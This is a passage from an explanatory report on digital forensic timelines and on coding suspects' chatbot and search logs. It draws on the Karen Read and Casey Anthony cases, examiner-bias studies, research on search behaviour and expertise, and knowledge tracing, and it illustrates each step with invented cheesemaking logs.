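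Ian Whiffin, who works for the forensic software company Cellebrite, read the same data differently. According to Patkin, he testified at the 2025 retrial that McCabe had made two searches, a badly misspelt one at 6:23 and the "hos long" one at 6:24. He said 2:27 was when the tab was "brought into focus", and that she had used it then to look at youth sports websites. The 6:23 and 6:24 searches were missing from the phone's browsing history. Whiffin thought the phone never added them because the pages had not finished loading, and he found no gaps in the history database that would point to a deletion.

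Jessica Hyde, another examiner called by the prosecution, testified that the "hos long" search had left several artefacts on the phone, only one of which carried the 2:27 time, according to Patkin's *Karen Read trial jurors hear from digital expert* (2025). She also disputed that the search's presence in the write-ahead log meant someone had deleted it. Such a log holds new data waiting to be written to the main database as well as old data being removed from it. Hyde warned that misreading a tab's time could place a search days too early, because some people leave tabs open for a long time.

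The defence found weaknesses in this account. Under cross-examination, Hyde agreed that in her report she had called the definitive reason for the 2:27 time "unknown" and had described "great inconsistency" in tests of the search's timing. Whiffin tied the timestamp to the tab coming into focus, whereas Hyde said it marked when the tab went into the background or, for a new tab, when it opened, according to Boston 25 News. Whiffin also acknowledged that another company's analysis had shown the earlier time, the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2025) reported.

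The evidence for 6:24 is nevertheless much stronger, because several artefacts support it and anyone with a similar phone can test whether a tab keeps an old time when its user makes a new search. Hyde could show that the search was not made at 2:27 without knowing exactly what had written that time.

On Green's reading, 2:27 was the latest time McCabe could have made the search, but if the tab opened at 2:27, that was the earliest she could have made it in that tab. Without the other artefacts, the search could then have happened at any time between 2:27 and when the police copied the phone, and the timeline would have needed a margin of many hours.

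### Two programs and two browsers in the Casey Anthony case

Casey Anthony's two-year-old daughter Caylee died in Florida on 16 June 2008. Prosecutors charged Anthony with murder and alleged that she had used chloroform. Examiners recovered a Firefox history from deleted space on the family computer. It included a visit on 21 March 2008 to a web page about chloroform.

Forensic Focus' *Computer Evidence in the Casey Anthony Trial* describes two reports that the sheriff's office had made from that history. The first, from August 2008, was made with a program called NetAnalysis and listed one visit to the page. The second, from December 2009, was made with another program, CacheBack, and listed 84 visits.

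After the trial, Craig Wilson, the developer of NetAnalysis, obtained the recovered file and read the disputed records by hand. He had a commercial interest, but his account in Digital Detective gives the contents of each field, so other examiners can check it. The browser recorded a visit to MySpace at 15:16:13 local time, with a count of 84 visits. It recorded the visit to the chloroform page 21 seconds later, at 15:16:34, with no count. In that version of Firefox, a missing count meant a single visit. The page's first and last visit times were also identical, as expected for a single visit.

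CacheBack had therefore given the chloroform page MySpace's visit count and visit time. A 21-second error hardly matters in most murder cases, but it could reverse the order of a question and its reply in a chatbot conversation.

Wilson writes that the examiner turned to a second program, CacheBack, to get local times adjusted for daylight saving, which the 2008 version of NetAnalysis could not display. CacheBack at first recovered nothing from the file. After its developer, John Bradley, worked on the problem for a few nights, it recovered 8,557 records, 320 fewer than NetAnalysis, and missed the MySpace record. The times the sheriff's office gave for the chloroform searches were still an hour off because of daylight saving, according to *Cops, prosecutors botched Casey Anthony evidence*, an investigation by the Orlando television station WKMG.

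ABA Journal's *Casey Anthony Prosecutors Defend Their Ethics, Cite Misdirected Email on Software Issues* reported that Bradley later agreed there had been only one visit and said he had told the prosecution about the error, but that jurors never heard his correction. Prosecutors cited a misdirected email and pointed out that the defence had known of the discrepancy and used it at trial. Accounts also differ on how the figure of 84 visits reached the jury. WKMG reported that a consultant for the sheriff had testified to it, whereas Belkasoft, another forensic software company, published an account in which a defence lawyer displayed it by accident.

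The sheriff's office made a different mistake with the records for 16 June, the day Caylee died. Less than two months before the trial, a prosecutor asked for the computer's internet history for that day. An investigator sent a spreadsheet with 17 entries from Internet Explorer, a browser that Anthony had apparently stopped using months earlier. WKMG found that the spreadsheet left out 1,247 Firefox entries, or 98.7% of the day's total, including a search about suffocation logged at 2:51 p.m.

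The sheriff's office said that nobody had asked its examiner to search for the word "suffocation". Such a search might have failed anyway, because the user had typed "suffication". Examiners had known for years that Anthony preferred Firefox, and they had found the chloroform searches in deleted Firefox records. A timeline can give accurate times for every entry and still leave out the browser the suspect used. A jury found Anthony not guilty of murder in July 2011, before the missed search became public.

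Anthony's lawyer, Jose Baez, knew about the suffocation search and argued that her father, George, had made it at 1:51 p.m., saying the browser's times were an hour ahead because of daylight saving. The hour mattered because George Anthony said he had left for work at about 2:30. WKMG compared the browser with records that the family computer had not produced:

- Photobucket, a photo-sharing site, had its own record of a picture that Anthony uploaded that morning. The browser put this activity at 11:27, and Photobucket's time matched to within seconds. If the browser had been an hour ahead, the site would have recorded 10:27.
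- Phone company records showed Anthony answering a call at 2:52:53 p.m. The browsing session that included the search ended at 2:52:55.
- An examiner who started the computer in July 2008 found that its clock was right.

The photo is the best of these checks because two systems recorded the same action on the day in question. Such a check can still easily go wrong. The investigator's spreadsheet listed the upload time as 9:27 because nobody had converted Photobucket's record from Mountain Time, which is two hours behind Florida. The phone call is weaker evidence because people browse while they talk, and the July reading establishes little about June.

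Baez told the station that several experts had confirmed the earlier time and that one had found system files to support it. Nobody has released those files, so outsiders can't compare them with the photo. He also said that browser data alone cannot prove who was at the keyboard. A correct clock would not have settled that question either, and WKMG addressed it separately, using the account's password protection and its chat login.

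### Testing an interpretation

An examiner who is unsure what a timestamp means can repeat the action and look at the result. Boston 25 News reported that Whiffin recreated the data on test phones. According to the Boston station WHDH, he made new searches in an open tab in court and showed jurors that the stored time did not change, even though it was labeled "last viewed time". He said Cellebrite had removed the timestamp from its reports in 2023 because of his tests.

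As with the chatbot apps, the test should use the suspect's version of the software. Read's lawyers asked Hyde whether Apple's source code would have been a better guide. She answered that an examiner doesn't need it to interpret an artefact, and that reading it would be onerous. Green had sworn in an affidavit that a recorded search about digesting food came from the user, but further testing persuaded him that Apple had probably suggested it.

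For Nora's chatbot app, an examiner could start a conversation on Monday, add a question on Wednesday, rename the conversation on Friday and see which stored times change on each day. This works less well for a provider record, because the company can change its servers without updating the app, and a test in December may not show what the system did in February. In that case the investigator has to ask the company what each time field meant on the date in question, and should get the answer in writing.

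Running a second forensic program is quicker, and the Anthony case shows its value. If the two programs disagree, the examiner knows to open the raw record. Agreement is less informative, because both programs may misread a field in the same way or copy the same misleading label.

An independent record is the best safeguard against a mistake that all the software shares. For Nora, that record might be a shop's receipt for rennet or the provider's copy of a message she sent from her phone. A history that her phone received from her laptop isn't independent, because it would repeat any error in the laptop's clock.

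### Language models as timeline analysts

The timeline for one computer can run to millions of lines, so it is tempting to hand the work to a language model. *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset* (Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon, 2025) proposes a standard way to measure how well a model does this work. The researchers acted out a short session on a Windows 11 machine, recorded the screen, and extracted the timeline with a forensic program called Plaso. Because they knew what had happened, they could write out the correct answers. Each event in their summaries has an earliest and a latest possible time, so the format allows for margins of error.

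They then gave about 2,000 lines of the timeline to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and scored it on three tasks: finding entries that contained particular terms, picking out suspicious events, and combining many small entries into meaningful events such as "the user searched Google". They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how closely the wording matched the correct answers, using four measures and their average.

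| Task | Average score without extra help | Average score with extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Find particular terms | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Pick out suspicious events | 0.127 | 0.984 |
| Summarise one type of event | 0.134 | 1.000 |
| Summarise several types of event | 0.106 | 0.775 |

The extra help explains most of the improvement. For suspicious events, it was a list of keywords and the events they indicated, and for the summaries, it was a ready-made program that did the work once the model ran it. Studiawan and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score shows GPT-4o could follow instructions to operate a tool, not that it understood the events. The figures for finding terms are also inconsistent, since the study's text reports a perfect score with extra help but its results table does not.

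The 0.775 for several types of event is the most relevant result for ordering. The model often found the right events but put those in the middle of the list out of chronological order. Ordinary software can sort a list by time without error, so there's little reason to leave that step to a language model.

The low scores without help are harder to interpret, because matching words is a poor measure of accuracy. A correct answer in different words scores badly. A worse problem for this kind of work is that an otherwise perfect answer would lose very little for giving 2:27 instead of 6:24. A better test would count how many pairs of entries the model put in the right order, and check whether it left a pair unordered when the margins overlapped.

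GPT-4o is also old by the standards of late 2026, so its scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Newer models may help find entries that a keyword search would miss, such as a message in which Nora describes rennet without naming it. An examiner can check each suggestion against the raw record before adding it to the timeline.

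## How are first contacts, troubleshooting and dead ends identified?

A timeline orders the entries, but someone still has to read each one and decide what it is. A question about soft curd could mean that a batch went wrong or that the person was just curious. Social scientists handle judgements like this by coding. They define a small set of labels in a codebook, and readers called coders apply the labels to each entry, so that others can repeat and check the work.

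A limited search of public sources found no published standard for coding a suspect's chatbot log, but most of the parts for one exist in other fields. Education researchers label the questions that students ask chatbots and measure how often two coders agree. Some forensic procedures require examiners to record what they see in the evidence before they hear about the suspect. The labels for first mention, first supply and dead ends are a proposal, as is the combination of all these parts. No published study has tested the combination on a criminal case.

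### The procedure

1. Experts examine the physical evidence and list the key items, without seeing the log.
2. Two coders, working separately, classify each question the suspect asked.
3. The coders receive the list of key items and mark the first mention and first supply of each.
4. They mark the first and last entries for each approach the suspect tried.
5. Someone else compares the two sets of labels and measures how well they agree, before the coders discuss them.

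The experts work without the log because reading it would influence their list. An expert who had just read forty chatbot replies about rennet would certainly list rennet and might forget salt, which the suspect never asked about. The list would then mostly contain things the chatbot had discussed, and the chatbot would look like the source of nearly everything.

Experts might also leave out what seems obvious to them. A professional cheesemaker, for example, may not think to write down that long-life milk won't set. Experts can add such items after seeing the log, as long as they record when and why. In linear sequential unmasking, a fingerprint examiner describes the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that examiners who then change their description should likewise document the change.

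The coders classify the questions before they get the list for a similar reason. If they knew that calcium mattered, they might read a vague question about "something to firm it up" as a reference to it. Five labels cover most questions:

| Label | What the person is asking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | What the subject involves | What cheeses can I make at home? |
| Method | How to do a particular step | How long do I press it? |
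| Purchase | Where to get something | Who sells cheese moulds? |
| Troubleshooting | Why an attempt failed or how to correct it | Why did my cheese crack? |
| Checking | Whether something they have done or believe is right | I used 10 grams of salt. Is that enough? |

Researchers use similar labels. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) sorted programming students' questions into categories that included conceptual, debugging and checking questions. Checking seems to need its own label. When GPT-5 coded student messages for *Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* (2026), it added a category that was not in the codebook, for checking calculations in completed work, and put 28% of the messages in it.

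The codebook should stay short. In *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026), a language model's labels produced 357 categories even after the researchers had merged similar ones. That many categories may be useful for exploring how students talk, but two people could hardly apply them consistently. Coders should still be able to give one message several labels, because a message that reports a failure and asks where to buy a replacement part is both troubleshooting and purchase. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that its coding oversimplified messages that did more than one thing.

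### An invented log

Nora's entries are too scattered to code in full, so this example uses an invented log from Emil, another fictional beginner. Investigators find a cheese in his kitchen, along with rennet and a bottle of calcium chloride, a salt that helps shop-bought milk form a firm curd. Their experts list rennet, calcium chloride and ordinary salt as the key items. To confirm that calcium chloride belongs on the list, they make a batch without it, using the same milk, and the curd is too soft to cut.

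| Entry | What the record contains | Label | Key items | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, 2 March | Search on making cheese | Orientation | None | None |
| E2, 5 March | Search on why cheese set with vinegar won't melt | Troubleshooting | None | Vinegar: first and last seen |
| E3, 10 March | Search on how much rennet to use | Method | Rennet: first mention | Rennet: first seen |
| E4, 14 March | Chatbot question about a curd that is still soft an hour after adding rennet; the reply suggests calcium chloride | Troubleshooting | Calcium chloride: first supply | Rennet: last seen |
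| E5, 15 March | Search for somewhere to buy calcium chloride | Purchase | Calcium chloride: first mention | Calcium chloride: first seen |
| E6, 17 March | Receipt for calcium chloride | None, as it is not a question | None new | Calcium chloride: last seen |

Rennet has a first mention but no surviving first supply. The results pages for E1 and E2 may have named it, so the coders mark both searches as possible supplies with unknown content. Salt has neither a mention nor a supply. The coders should report this absence, because Emil evidently salted his cheese, yet the surviving records don't show him asking how.

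Calcium chloride appears in the chatbot's replies one day before Emil mentions it. This is consistent with him learning about it from the chatbot, but it takes a separate test to decide whether the order is enough to show where he got it. The coders also record that he asked about the dose of rennet, but they don't decide what his wording implies about his prior knowledge.

The label for E2 is the most debatable. Emil may have made a cheese with vinegar and found that it didn't melt. Or he may have read that such cheeses don't melt and wondered why, which would make the search closer to orientation. Careful coders could disagree, so the coding record should keep both labels.

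### What a troubleshooting question adds

A troubleshooting question usually implies that the person has tried something. Emil could have searched for the dose of rennet while still planning, but his question on 14 March suggests that he had put rennet into milk by then. The question therefore gives a latest date for an attempt that the log doesn't otherwise record, but no earliest date, since he could have tried rennet before he searched for the dose.

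The detail in Emil's question also indicates what he could observe. He noticed that the curd was soft, knew how long he had waited, and thought it should have set by then. He didn't know the cause, or wasn't sure of it. If he had written only "it didn't work", the message would still suggest an attempt but would reveal little about how well he could judge a curd.

Coders should check whether the person volunteered the detail. If the chatbot had first asked, "Is the curd still soft after an hour?" and Emil had answered "yes", the observation would be his, but the idea to look for it would have come from the chatbot. Someone who reads only his messages could credit him with more skill than he had.

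The question may not describe a real attempt. Emil could have been reading ahead, asking for a friend, or trying to understand a video. A photograph of the curd would be evidence of a real attempt. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the 2025 laboratory trial, reports that 60% of the participants with chatbots uploaded images, so the log is worth checking for them. An investigator can also look for evidence outside the log, such as a receipt for milk from before 14 March or spoiled curd in the bin.

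Messages about a failed batch are easy to confuse with messages about an unhelpful chatbot reply. If Emil writes, "No, I meant cow's milk," he is correcting the chatbot, and the message is not evidence that he made anything. Education researchers put such messages in separate categories. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) has a category for repair requests to the chatbot, and *Dataset of GenAI-Assisted Information Problem Solving in Education* (2026) has one for questions that a student asks again because the first reply was unsatisfactory.

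### When an approach disappears from the log

Vinegar does not appear in Emil's log after 5 March, but that alone does not show it was a dead end. Calcium chloride also disappears, after the receipt of 17 March, because it worked. Once the curd set properly, Emil had nothing left to ask. A coder who treated silence as failure would wrongly label calcium chloride a dead end.

People also continue an approach elsewhere. Hong and colleagues report that both groups in the 2025 trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. If Emil had moved from typed questions to a video or a neighbour's kitchen, his chat log would look the same as if he had given up. He could also have deleted the later entries.

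Even with the complete conversation, it can be hard to tell whether a user's task was completed. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two annotators read 300 conversations between users and chatbots and judged whether the task in each was completed, partly completed or not completed. They agreed on only 62%. Much of the disagreement concerned conversations with no concrete task, such as one in which the user just says "Hi". A suspect's chat log would also contain many conversations like this.

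The safer label for vinegar is "last seen 5 March". Coders should use "dead end" only when there is positive evidence that the suspect dropped an approach, such as a message saying so or discarded equipment. The experts can tell that Emil set the finished cheese with rennet, so vinegar was not part of his final method, but they can't tell from the cheese when he switched. The search of 10 March suggests that he had switched by then, but he might have been trying both. Participants in the 2025 trial could work on several tasks in parallel and repeat each as often as they liked, so an entry about one approach didn't mean they had stopped another.

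Once other evidence establishes a dead end, it can be evidence of what the person did not know. If Emil wanted cheese for a pizza, starting with vinegar suggests he didn't know that the result wouldn't melt. But the inference depends on his goal. Vinegar makes good cheese for frying, and if he wanted that on 5 March, he had chosen a suitable method and later changed his mind. People also drop workable approaches because they are expensive or tedious. If a chatbot recommended the dead end, the log may show that the suspect lost several days following its advice, which matters when estimating how much the chatbot helped.

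### What examiners find depends on what they know

Coders can label only the entries they notice. In a study published in 2021, Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested how background information affects what digital examiners find. They gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same copy of a work computer and the same scenario, a leak of confidential information. The examiners worked alone, according to Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, and had four to five hours, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*.

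The groups of examiners differed in the background information they received. One group learned that the suspect had confessed. Another received a weak hint of guilt, that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage conflict. A third received information that pointed to innocence, and a control group got only the scenario. Sunde and Dror then counted how many of 11 chosen traces, such as emails and chats, each examiner had reported.

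Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reported that none of the examiners found all 11. About two thirds found between five and eight, and about a quarter found four or fewer. The innocence group found the fewest. The group with the weak hint found significantly more, while the group that knew of the confession did about the same as the control group. So strong evidence of guilt did not simply make examiners search harder. Perhaps the ambiguous hint gave them something to resolve, but the experiment can't confirm that.

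An entry that a coder overlooks distorts the timeline just as a missing record does. If the coder misses the reply that first named calcium chloride, for instance, Emil's next message about it may suggest that he already knew of it.

Examiners who received identical information also disagreed with each other. Sunde and Dror measured consistency within each group on a scale where 0.80 or more is strong and below 0.667 is inadequate. The highest scores for finding the traces were 0.51 in the confession group and 0.44 in the innocence group. Bastian adds that consistency was also low when examiners interpreted the traces and drew conclusions. Hiding the case theory from examiners would therefore not be enough to make them agree.

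The four groups had only about 13 people each, 53 in total, and their task was to find traces on a work computer rather than to label questions. But a larger test also found that examiners can differ over basic facts. In *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*, Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues (2022) gave 102 examiners the same hard drive and 24 multiple-choice questions. The examiners averaged 18.45 correct answers. All 102 identified the version of Windows, but only 49 could say when the user had last opened the Downloads folder. Guttman and colleagues caution that the test does not establish an error rate for the field. Most of those who registered never submitted answers, and the examiners who did may not be typical.

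### Independent coding

Using two coders helps only if they work separately. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and a further examination missed the mistake. A US government report quoted in *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) concluded that knowing the first examiner's finding had "tainted" the verification. A second coder who sees that a colleague has labelled E2 as troubleshooting risks the same bias.

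For first mentions, the coders should pool what they find. If each coder notices 60% of the relevant entries and their misses are unrelated, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so together they would find 84%. In practice they'd probably find fewer, because an entry that is hard for one coder to spot is often hard for the other. They can check every candidate against the raw record, so a false alarm takes a few minutes to rule out, whereas an entry that both coders miss could change the conclusion.

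### Measuring agreement

The coders need to know how often they agree on the question labels. The raw percentage overstates their reliability because they will sometimes choose the same label by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the share of entries on which the coders agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label, then kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

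| Study | What the coders labelled | Who coded | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* | 50 student messages | Two people | 68% | 0.48 |
| *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* | 100 student exchanges | People and a language model | 82% | 0.74 |
| *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* | 287 student messages | An expert and a language model | 84% | 0.78 |
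| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Whether a task was completed | Two people | 62% | 0.25 |

*Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* reports 68% agreement and a kappa of 0.48, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 38% of messages. Direct questions accounted for 11 of the 16 disagreements, which is discouraging for criminal logs because they may consist largely of direct questions. The better scores may not carry over either, because a programming student can paste in an error message, whereas Emil has to describe his curd in his own words.

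An overall percentage can also hide disagreement about the entries that matter. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and two coders each label ten as troubleshooting, with only four entries in common. They disagree on 12 entries and agree on 988, or 98.8%. Chance alone would produce about 98.0% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.39. Investigators should report agreement for each label separately and list the disputed entries.

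Even when a language model agrees with a human coder, a different model might label the same logs differently. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), changing the model that assigned the labels altered them three to five times more than quadrupling the amount of conversation it could see. Investigators who use a model should therefore record its exact version. They should also have human coders finish before seeing the model's labels, which could sway them. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people judged a face as more similar when they believed the software had rated it so, although the ratings were random.

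### Withholding the case theory

In ordinary police work, it is hard to keep the case theory from the person who reads the log. *A Ronin Without a Master* describes how specialists in England and Wales typically extract the data and hand it back, often on a USB stick, to the investigating officer to interpret. That officer usually knows whom the police suspect and why.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022) describes one solution, in which a case manager knows the background and gives the examiners only what they need until they have reached their conclusions. In Emil's case, the case manager would not tell the coders that the police blame the chatbot or that Emil has confessed.

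*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* offers a test for deciding what coders need to know. Information is relevant to the task if it changes how probable the evidence would be under one of the competing explanations. If Emil helps at a school cookery club, the coders should know, because he might have asked about a pupil's soft curd without making any himself. They don't need to know about a confession, because although it makes it more likely that he made cheese, it doesn't change how likely someone who had made cheese would be to ask that question.

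Sunde is cautious about importing such methods from fingerprint work. In Forensic Focus' *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*, she compared an examiner with too little context to someone walking into a library, and said that sequential unmasking needs more research in digital forensics. Many of the examiners in her experiment said they had considered competing hypotheses, but most did so only in their heads, and the results still indicated bias. She favours a structured, documented approach. For E2, the coders would write down both explanations (Emil had made a cheese with vinegar, or he had only read about one) and list the evidence for each before choosing a label.

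## Can a person's questions show what they already knew?

Emil had evidently come across the word "rennet" before he searched for how much to use. He might have known for years what rennet does, or he might have copied the word from a recipe a minute earlier. The coders leave that open, so an investigator still has to decide what a question's wording shows about its writer's prior knowledge.

Researchers studied this question long before chatbots became popular, mainly to help search engines tailor results to beginners or experts. Their subjects had little reason to disguise what they knew, and most of the findings are averages over large groups.

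### How experts and beginners search

White, Dumais and Teevan (2009), in *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, compared the search logs of experts and non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science, and built a model to predict expertise from how people searched. Experts were more successful than other people only in their own field, according to *How Users Search and What They Search for in the Medical Domain* (Palotti, Hanbury and colleagues, 2015). A finance expert, for example, did no better than a non-expert when searching for medical information. This suggests that the logs reflected knowledge of a subject and not just skill with search engines.

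The weak point is how White and colleagues decided who was an expert. They had logs but no test results, so they assumed that medical experts had made the searches leading to PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For computer science they used a digital library of research papers in the same way. Palotti and colleagues object that an estimated one third of PubMed's users are laypeople, and that practising doctors use it less than researchers do. A model trained on these labels may partly learn to recognise people who look up research papers, whether or not they are experts. Nora, for example, could open a dairy science journal on her first evening without understanding it.

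Knowing a field is also different from knowing a particular technique within it. *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome* (2015) found that people who were highly proficient in a particular programming language searched differently and more effectively than people with general programming expertise. Fluent questions about biology are therefore weak evidence of a particular laboratory skill, as is the Hyderabad doctor's medical degree.

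Experts use technical vocabulary more often than novices, but the difference is modest. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025), a paper on having a language model write search queries as different kinds of people might, cites older research that found experts were 50% more likely than novices to use technical vocabulary. Suppose that 30% of novices' searches about cheese contain a technical term, compared with 45% of experts' searches. A technical term then has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5 in favour of expertise. If an investigator thought Nora was equally likely to be an expert or a novice, one such search would raise the probability that she was an expert from 50% to 60%.

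Multiplying the ratios of many searches is valid only if each search provides new information. Once Nora has picked up the word "rennet", she will use it whenever she needs it, so ten searches containing it may add little evidence beyond the first. Multiplying a ratio of 1.5 for each search would give 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which could make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Wording also depends on things other than expertise. The 2025 paper cites research showing that people type shorter queries on phones than on computers, that non-native speakers have trouble composing queries in English, and that older adults reuse more words from the task they were given. If Nora grew up speaking another language, she might know exactly what rennet is but not its English name, and so ask for "the stuff from a calf's stomach that sets milk".

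### Where new words come from

If beginners pick up vocabulary as they search, their logs might show them learning. Eickhoff, Teevan and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons from the Journey*, looked for this in 26.4 million search sessions by 2.1 million users of a popular search engine in February 2013. They focused on the roughly 3% of sessions in which people were clearly trying to learn how to do something or learn about a topic. They measured a query's complexity by its hardest word, using a list of the ages at which native speakers typically learn each word.

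Queries became more complex as a session went on, more steeply in the learning sessions than in the others, and the increase tended to carry over into the user's next session on the same task. This fits the idea that people were learning, but the effect of any single page was small. In the how-to sessions, complexity jumped by more than one standard deviation in 38% of cases after the user spent at least 30 seconds on a page, compared with 33% when the user clicked on nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.38 / 0.33, or about 1.15, so a sudden jump in Nora's vocabulary would be almost useless as evidence that she had just learned something from a page. Eickhoff and colleagues found that query complexity also changes when people switch to a different task.

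They then built a program to predict which page visits would lead to learning. Given one visit that did and one that didn't, it would rank the pair correctly about 81% of the time. But nobody had tested what the users knew. "Learning" here meant that the next query was more complex and its results came from more websites. If Nora read that long-life milk won't set, understood it and closed her laptop, there would have been no next query to count.

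The most useful result for dating knowledge is about where users' new search words came from. In the how-to sessions, 44% of the words that users added to their queries had appeared on a page they had just spent at least 30 seconds on. The short extracts under the links on the results page contained 23%. These figures overlap because a word can appear in both places. But 49% of the new words had not appeared in the extracts or on any page the user had clicked.

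An investigator will therefore often find a person's first mention of a word but no surviving record of what first supplied it, even when most of the session is intact. The 49% figure covers all new words, including ordinary ones such as "cheap" that nobody needs to learn from a page. The share may be different for technical words such as "rennet". *The Role of Word-Eye-Fixations for Query Term Prediction* (2020) cites a finding that people searching in a specialist field had already seen a large share of their query words during the session.

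A word can also appear on the screen without the user reading it. *An Eye-Tracking Study of Query Reformulation* (Eickhoff, Dungs and Tran, 2015) recorded where ten students looked during 30 search sessions, mostly on biomedical questions. Of the words the students added to their queries, 43% had appeared on an earlier page, but the students had looked at only about half of these (21% of all added words). A log would suggest that the students had picked up the other half from the pages too, but there was no sign that they had seen those words there.

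One student without medical training was researching aspirin's effect on heart disease. The student read a paragraph about prostaglandins, a group of compounds in the body, and then added "prostaglandin" to the query. An ordinary log would have shown the same order of events even if the student had not read the word on that page. Ten students are too few to give a reliable percentage. People may also read a chatbot's reply more closely than a web page because it answers their own question.

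### Comparing questions with test scores

Eickhoff and colleagues inferred knowledge from behaviour, whereas Yu, Gadiraju and colleagues (2018) measured it directly in *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions*. They recruited people online and tested each of them on one of 11 topics, such as tornadoes or carpenter bees, by asking them to mark statements as true, false or "I don't know". The participants then searched the web for as long as they liked and took a final test, with a possible bonus for accuracy. After excluding unreliable participants, the researchers had 468 sessions.

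The average score rose from 41% to 59%, but about 30% of participants did not improve. Scores rose by only 5 percentage points for HIV, which people already knew a fair amount about, and by 31 points for Orcas Island, which few had heard of. Topic familiarity explained 42% of the differences in improvement. An investigator therefore can't tell from a long run of searches how much someone learned without also knowing what they knew beforehand.

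Yu and colleagues calculated how closely 70 features of each session correlated with the test results. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Feature of the session | Correlation with final score | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words per query | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Number of queries | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hardest word in any query | 0.09 | 0.10 |
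| Longest active time on one page | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The typed queries were barely related to what people knew. With 468 participants, a correlation of about 0.09 would arise by chance roughly one time in 20, so three or four of the 70 features could reach that level by chance. Time spent reading was the best predictor of improvement in the table, but a browser history often doesn't record it.

An earlier experiment had looked more promising. Among 35 people, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.344 between average query length and knowledge of the subject. But Palotti and colleagues point out that the experiment covered only one field and used participants' ratings of their own expertise.

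Suppose an investigator compares two people and guesses that the one with the longer queries knows more. If query length and knowledge both follow bell curves and *r* is the correlation between them, the guess will be right with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. This comes to 61% for Zhang's correlation and 52% for the one Yu and colleagues found, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Even the direction of some differences between experts and non-experts is uncertain. Yu and colleagues report that the non-experts in White's study usually ran more queries than the experts. Palotti and colleagues, who separated the groups by the search engines they used, concluded that medical experts were more persistent and interacted more with the search engine. An investigator who learned that Nora had asked 400 questions about cheese could cite these findings to argue either that she was an expert or that she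 wasn't.

Combining features works better than using one at a time. Yu and colleagues trained models to sort people into low, moderate and high knowledge, and the models outperformed a formula based on Zhang's work. But these classes describe knowledge of a whole topic, and an investigator needs to know about particular key items. Two people who each answered 12 out of 20 questions correctly could have as few as four correct answers in common. The classes also describe what people knew after searching, but the investigator needs to know what a suspect knew beforehand.

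### Knowledge tracing

Tutoring software has to estimate whether a student knows a particular item, such as how to add fractions. Many programs use knowledge tracing, which keeps a running probability that the student knows the item and updates it after each answer. The method requires four numbers:

- *p* is the probability that the student knew the item before answering.
- *s*, the slip rate, is the probability that a student who knows the item answers wrongly.
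- *g*, the guess rate, is the probability that a student who doesn't know it answers correctly.
- *t*, the learning rate, is the probability that a student who didn't know the item learns it from this exercise.

After a correct answer, the probability that the student already knew the item is

*q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*).

After a wrong answer, it is

*q* = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)).

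The program then allows for learning during the exercise, so the probability for the next question is *q* + (1 − *q*)*t*.

Suppose Nora has to answer a question in a cheesemaking course about whether long-life milk will form a firm curd. The program starts with *p* = 0.30, *s* = 0.10, *g* = 0.20 and *t* = 0.15. If she correctly answers no, *q* is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. Allowing for what she may have learned from the exercise, the program raises this to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.15, or about 0.71. If she gets it wrong, *q* falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or about 0.05, and the learning step raises it to 0.19.

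The first step is a likelihood ratio in another form. A correct answer is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 times as probable if Nora knows about the milk as it is if she doesn't. This is much stronger evidence than a technical word in a search, because the program selected a question that separates people who know the item from people who don't, and it had the right answer to check hers against.

Researchers have since extended the method to written conversations between tutors and students. A language model identifies the skill each tutor question requires and judges whether the student's reply is correct. These judgements replace the right and wrong answers in an exercise. The researchers can test the estimates by checking how well they predict the student's next reply.

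A tutoring program asks questions and marks the student's answers, but a suspect asks the chatbot questions, and a question like "Why won't my milk set?" can't be marked right or wrong. An analyst could adapt the tutoring method by redefining the slip and guess rates. The slip rate would be the chance that someone who knows the item asks as if they didn't, and the guess rate would be the chance that someone who doesn't know it writes as if they did. A tutoring company can estimate its rates from thousands of students who answer the same question. No comparable group of suspects exists, so the analyst would have to make up the rates or borrow them from people in very different circumstances.

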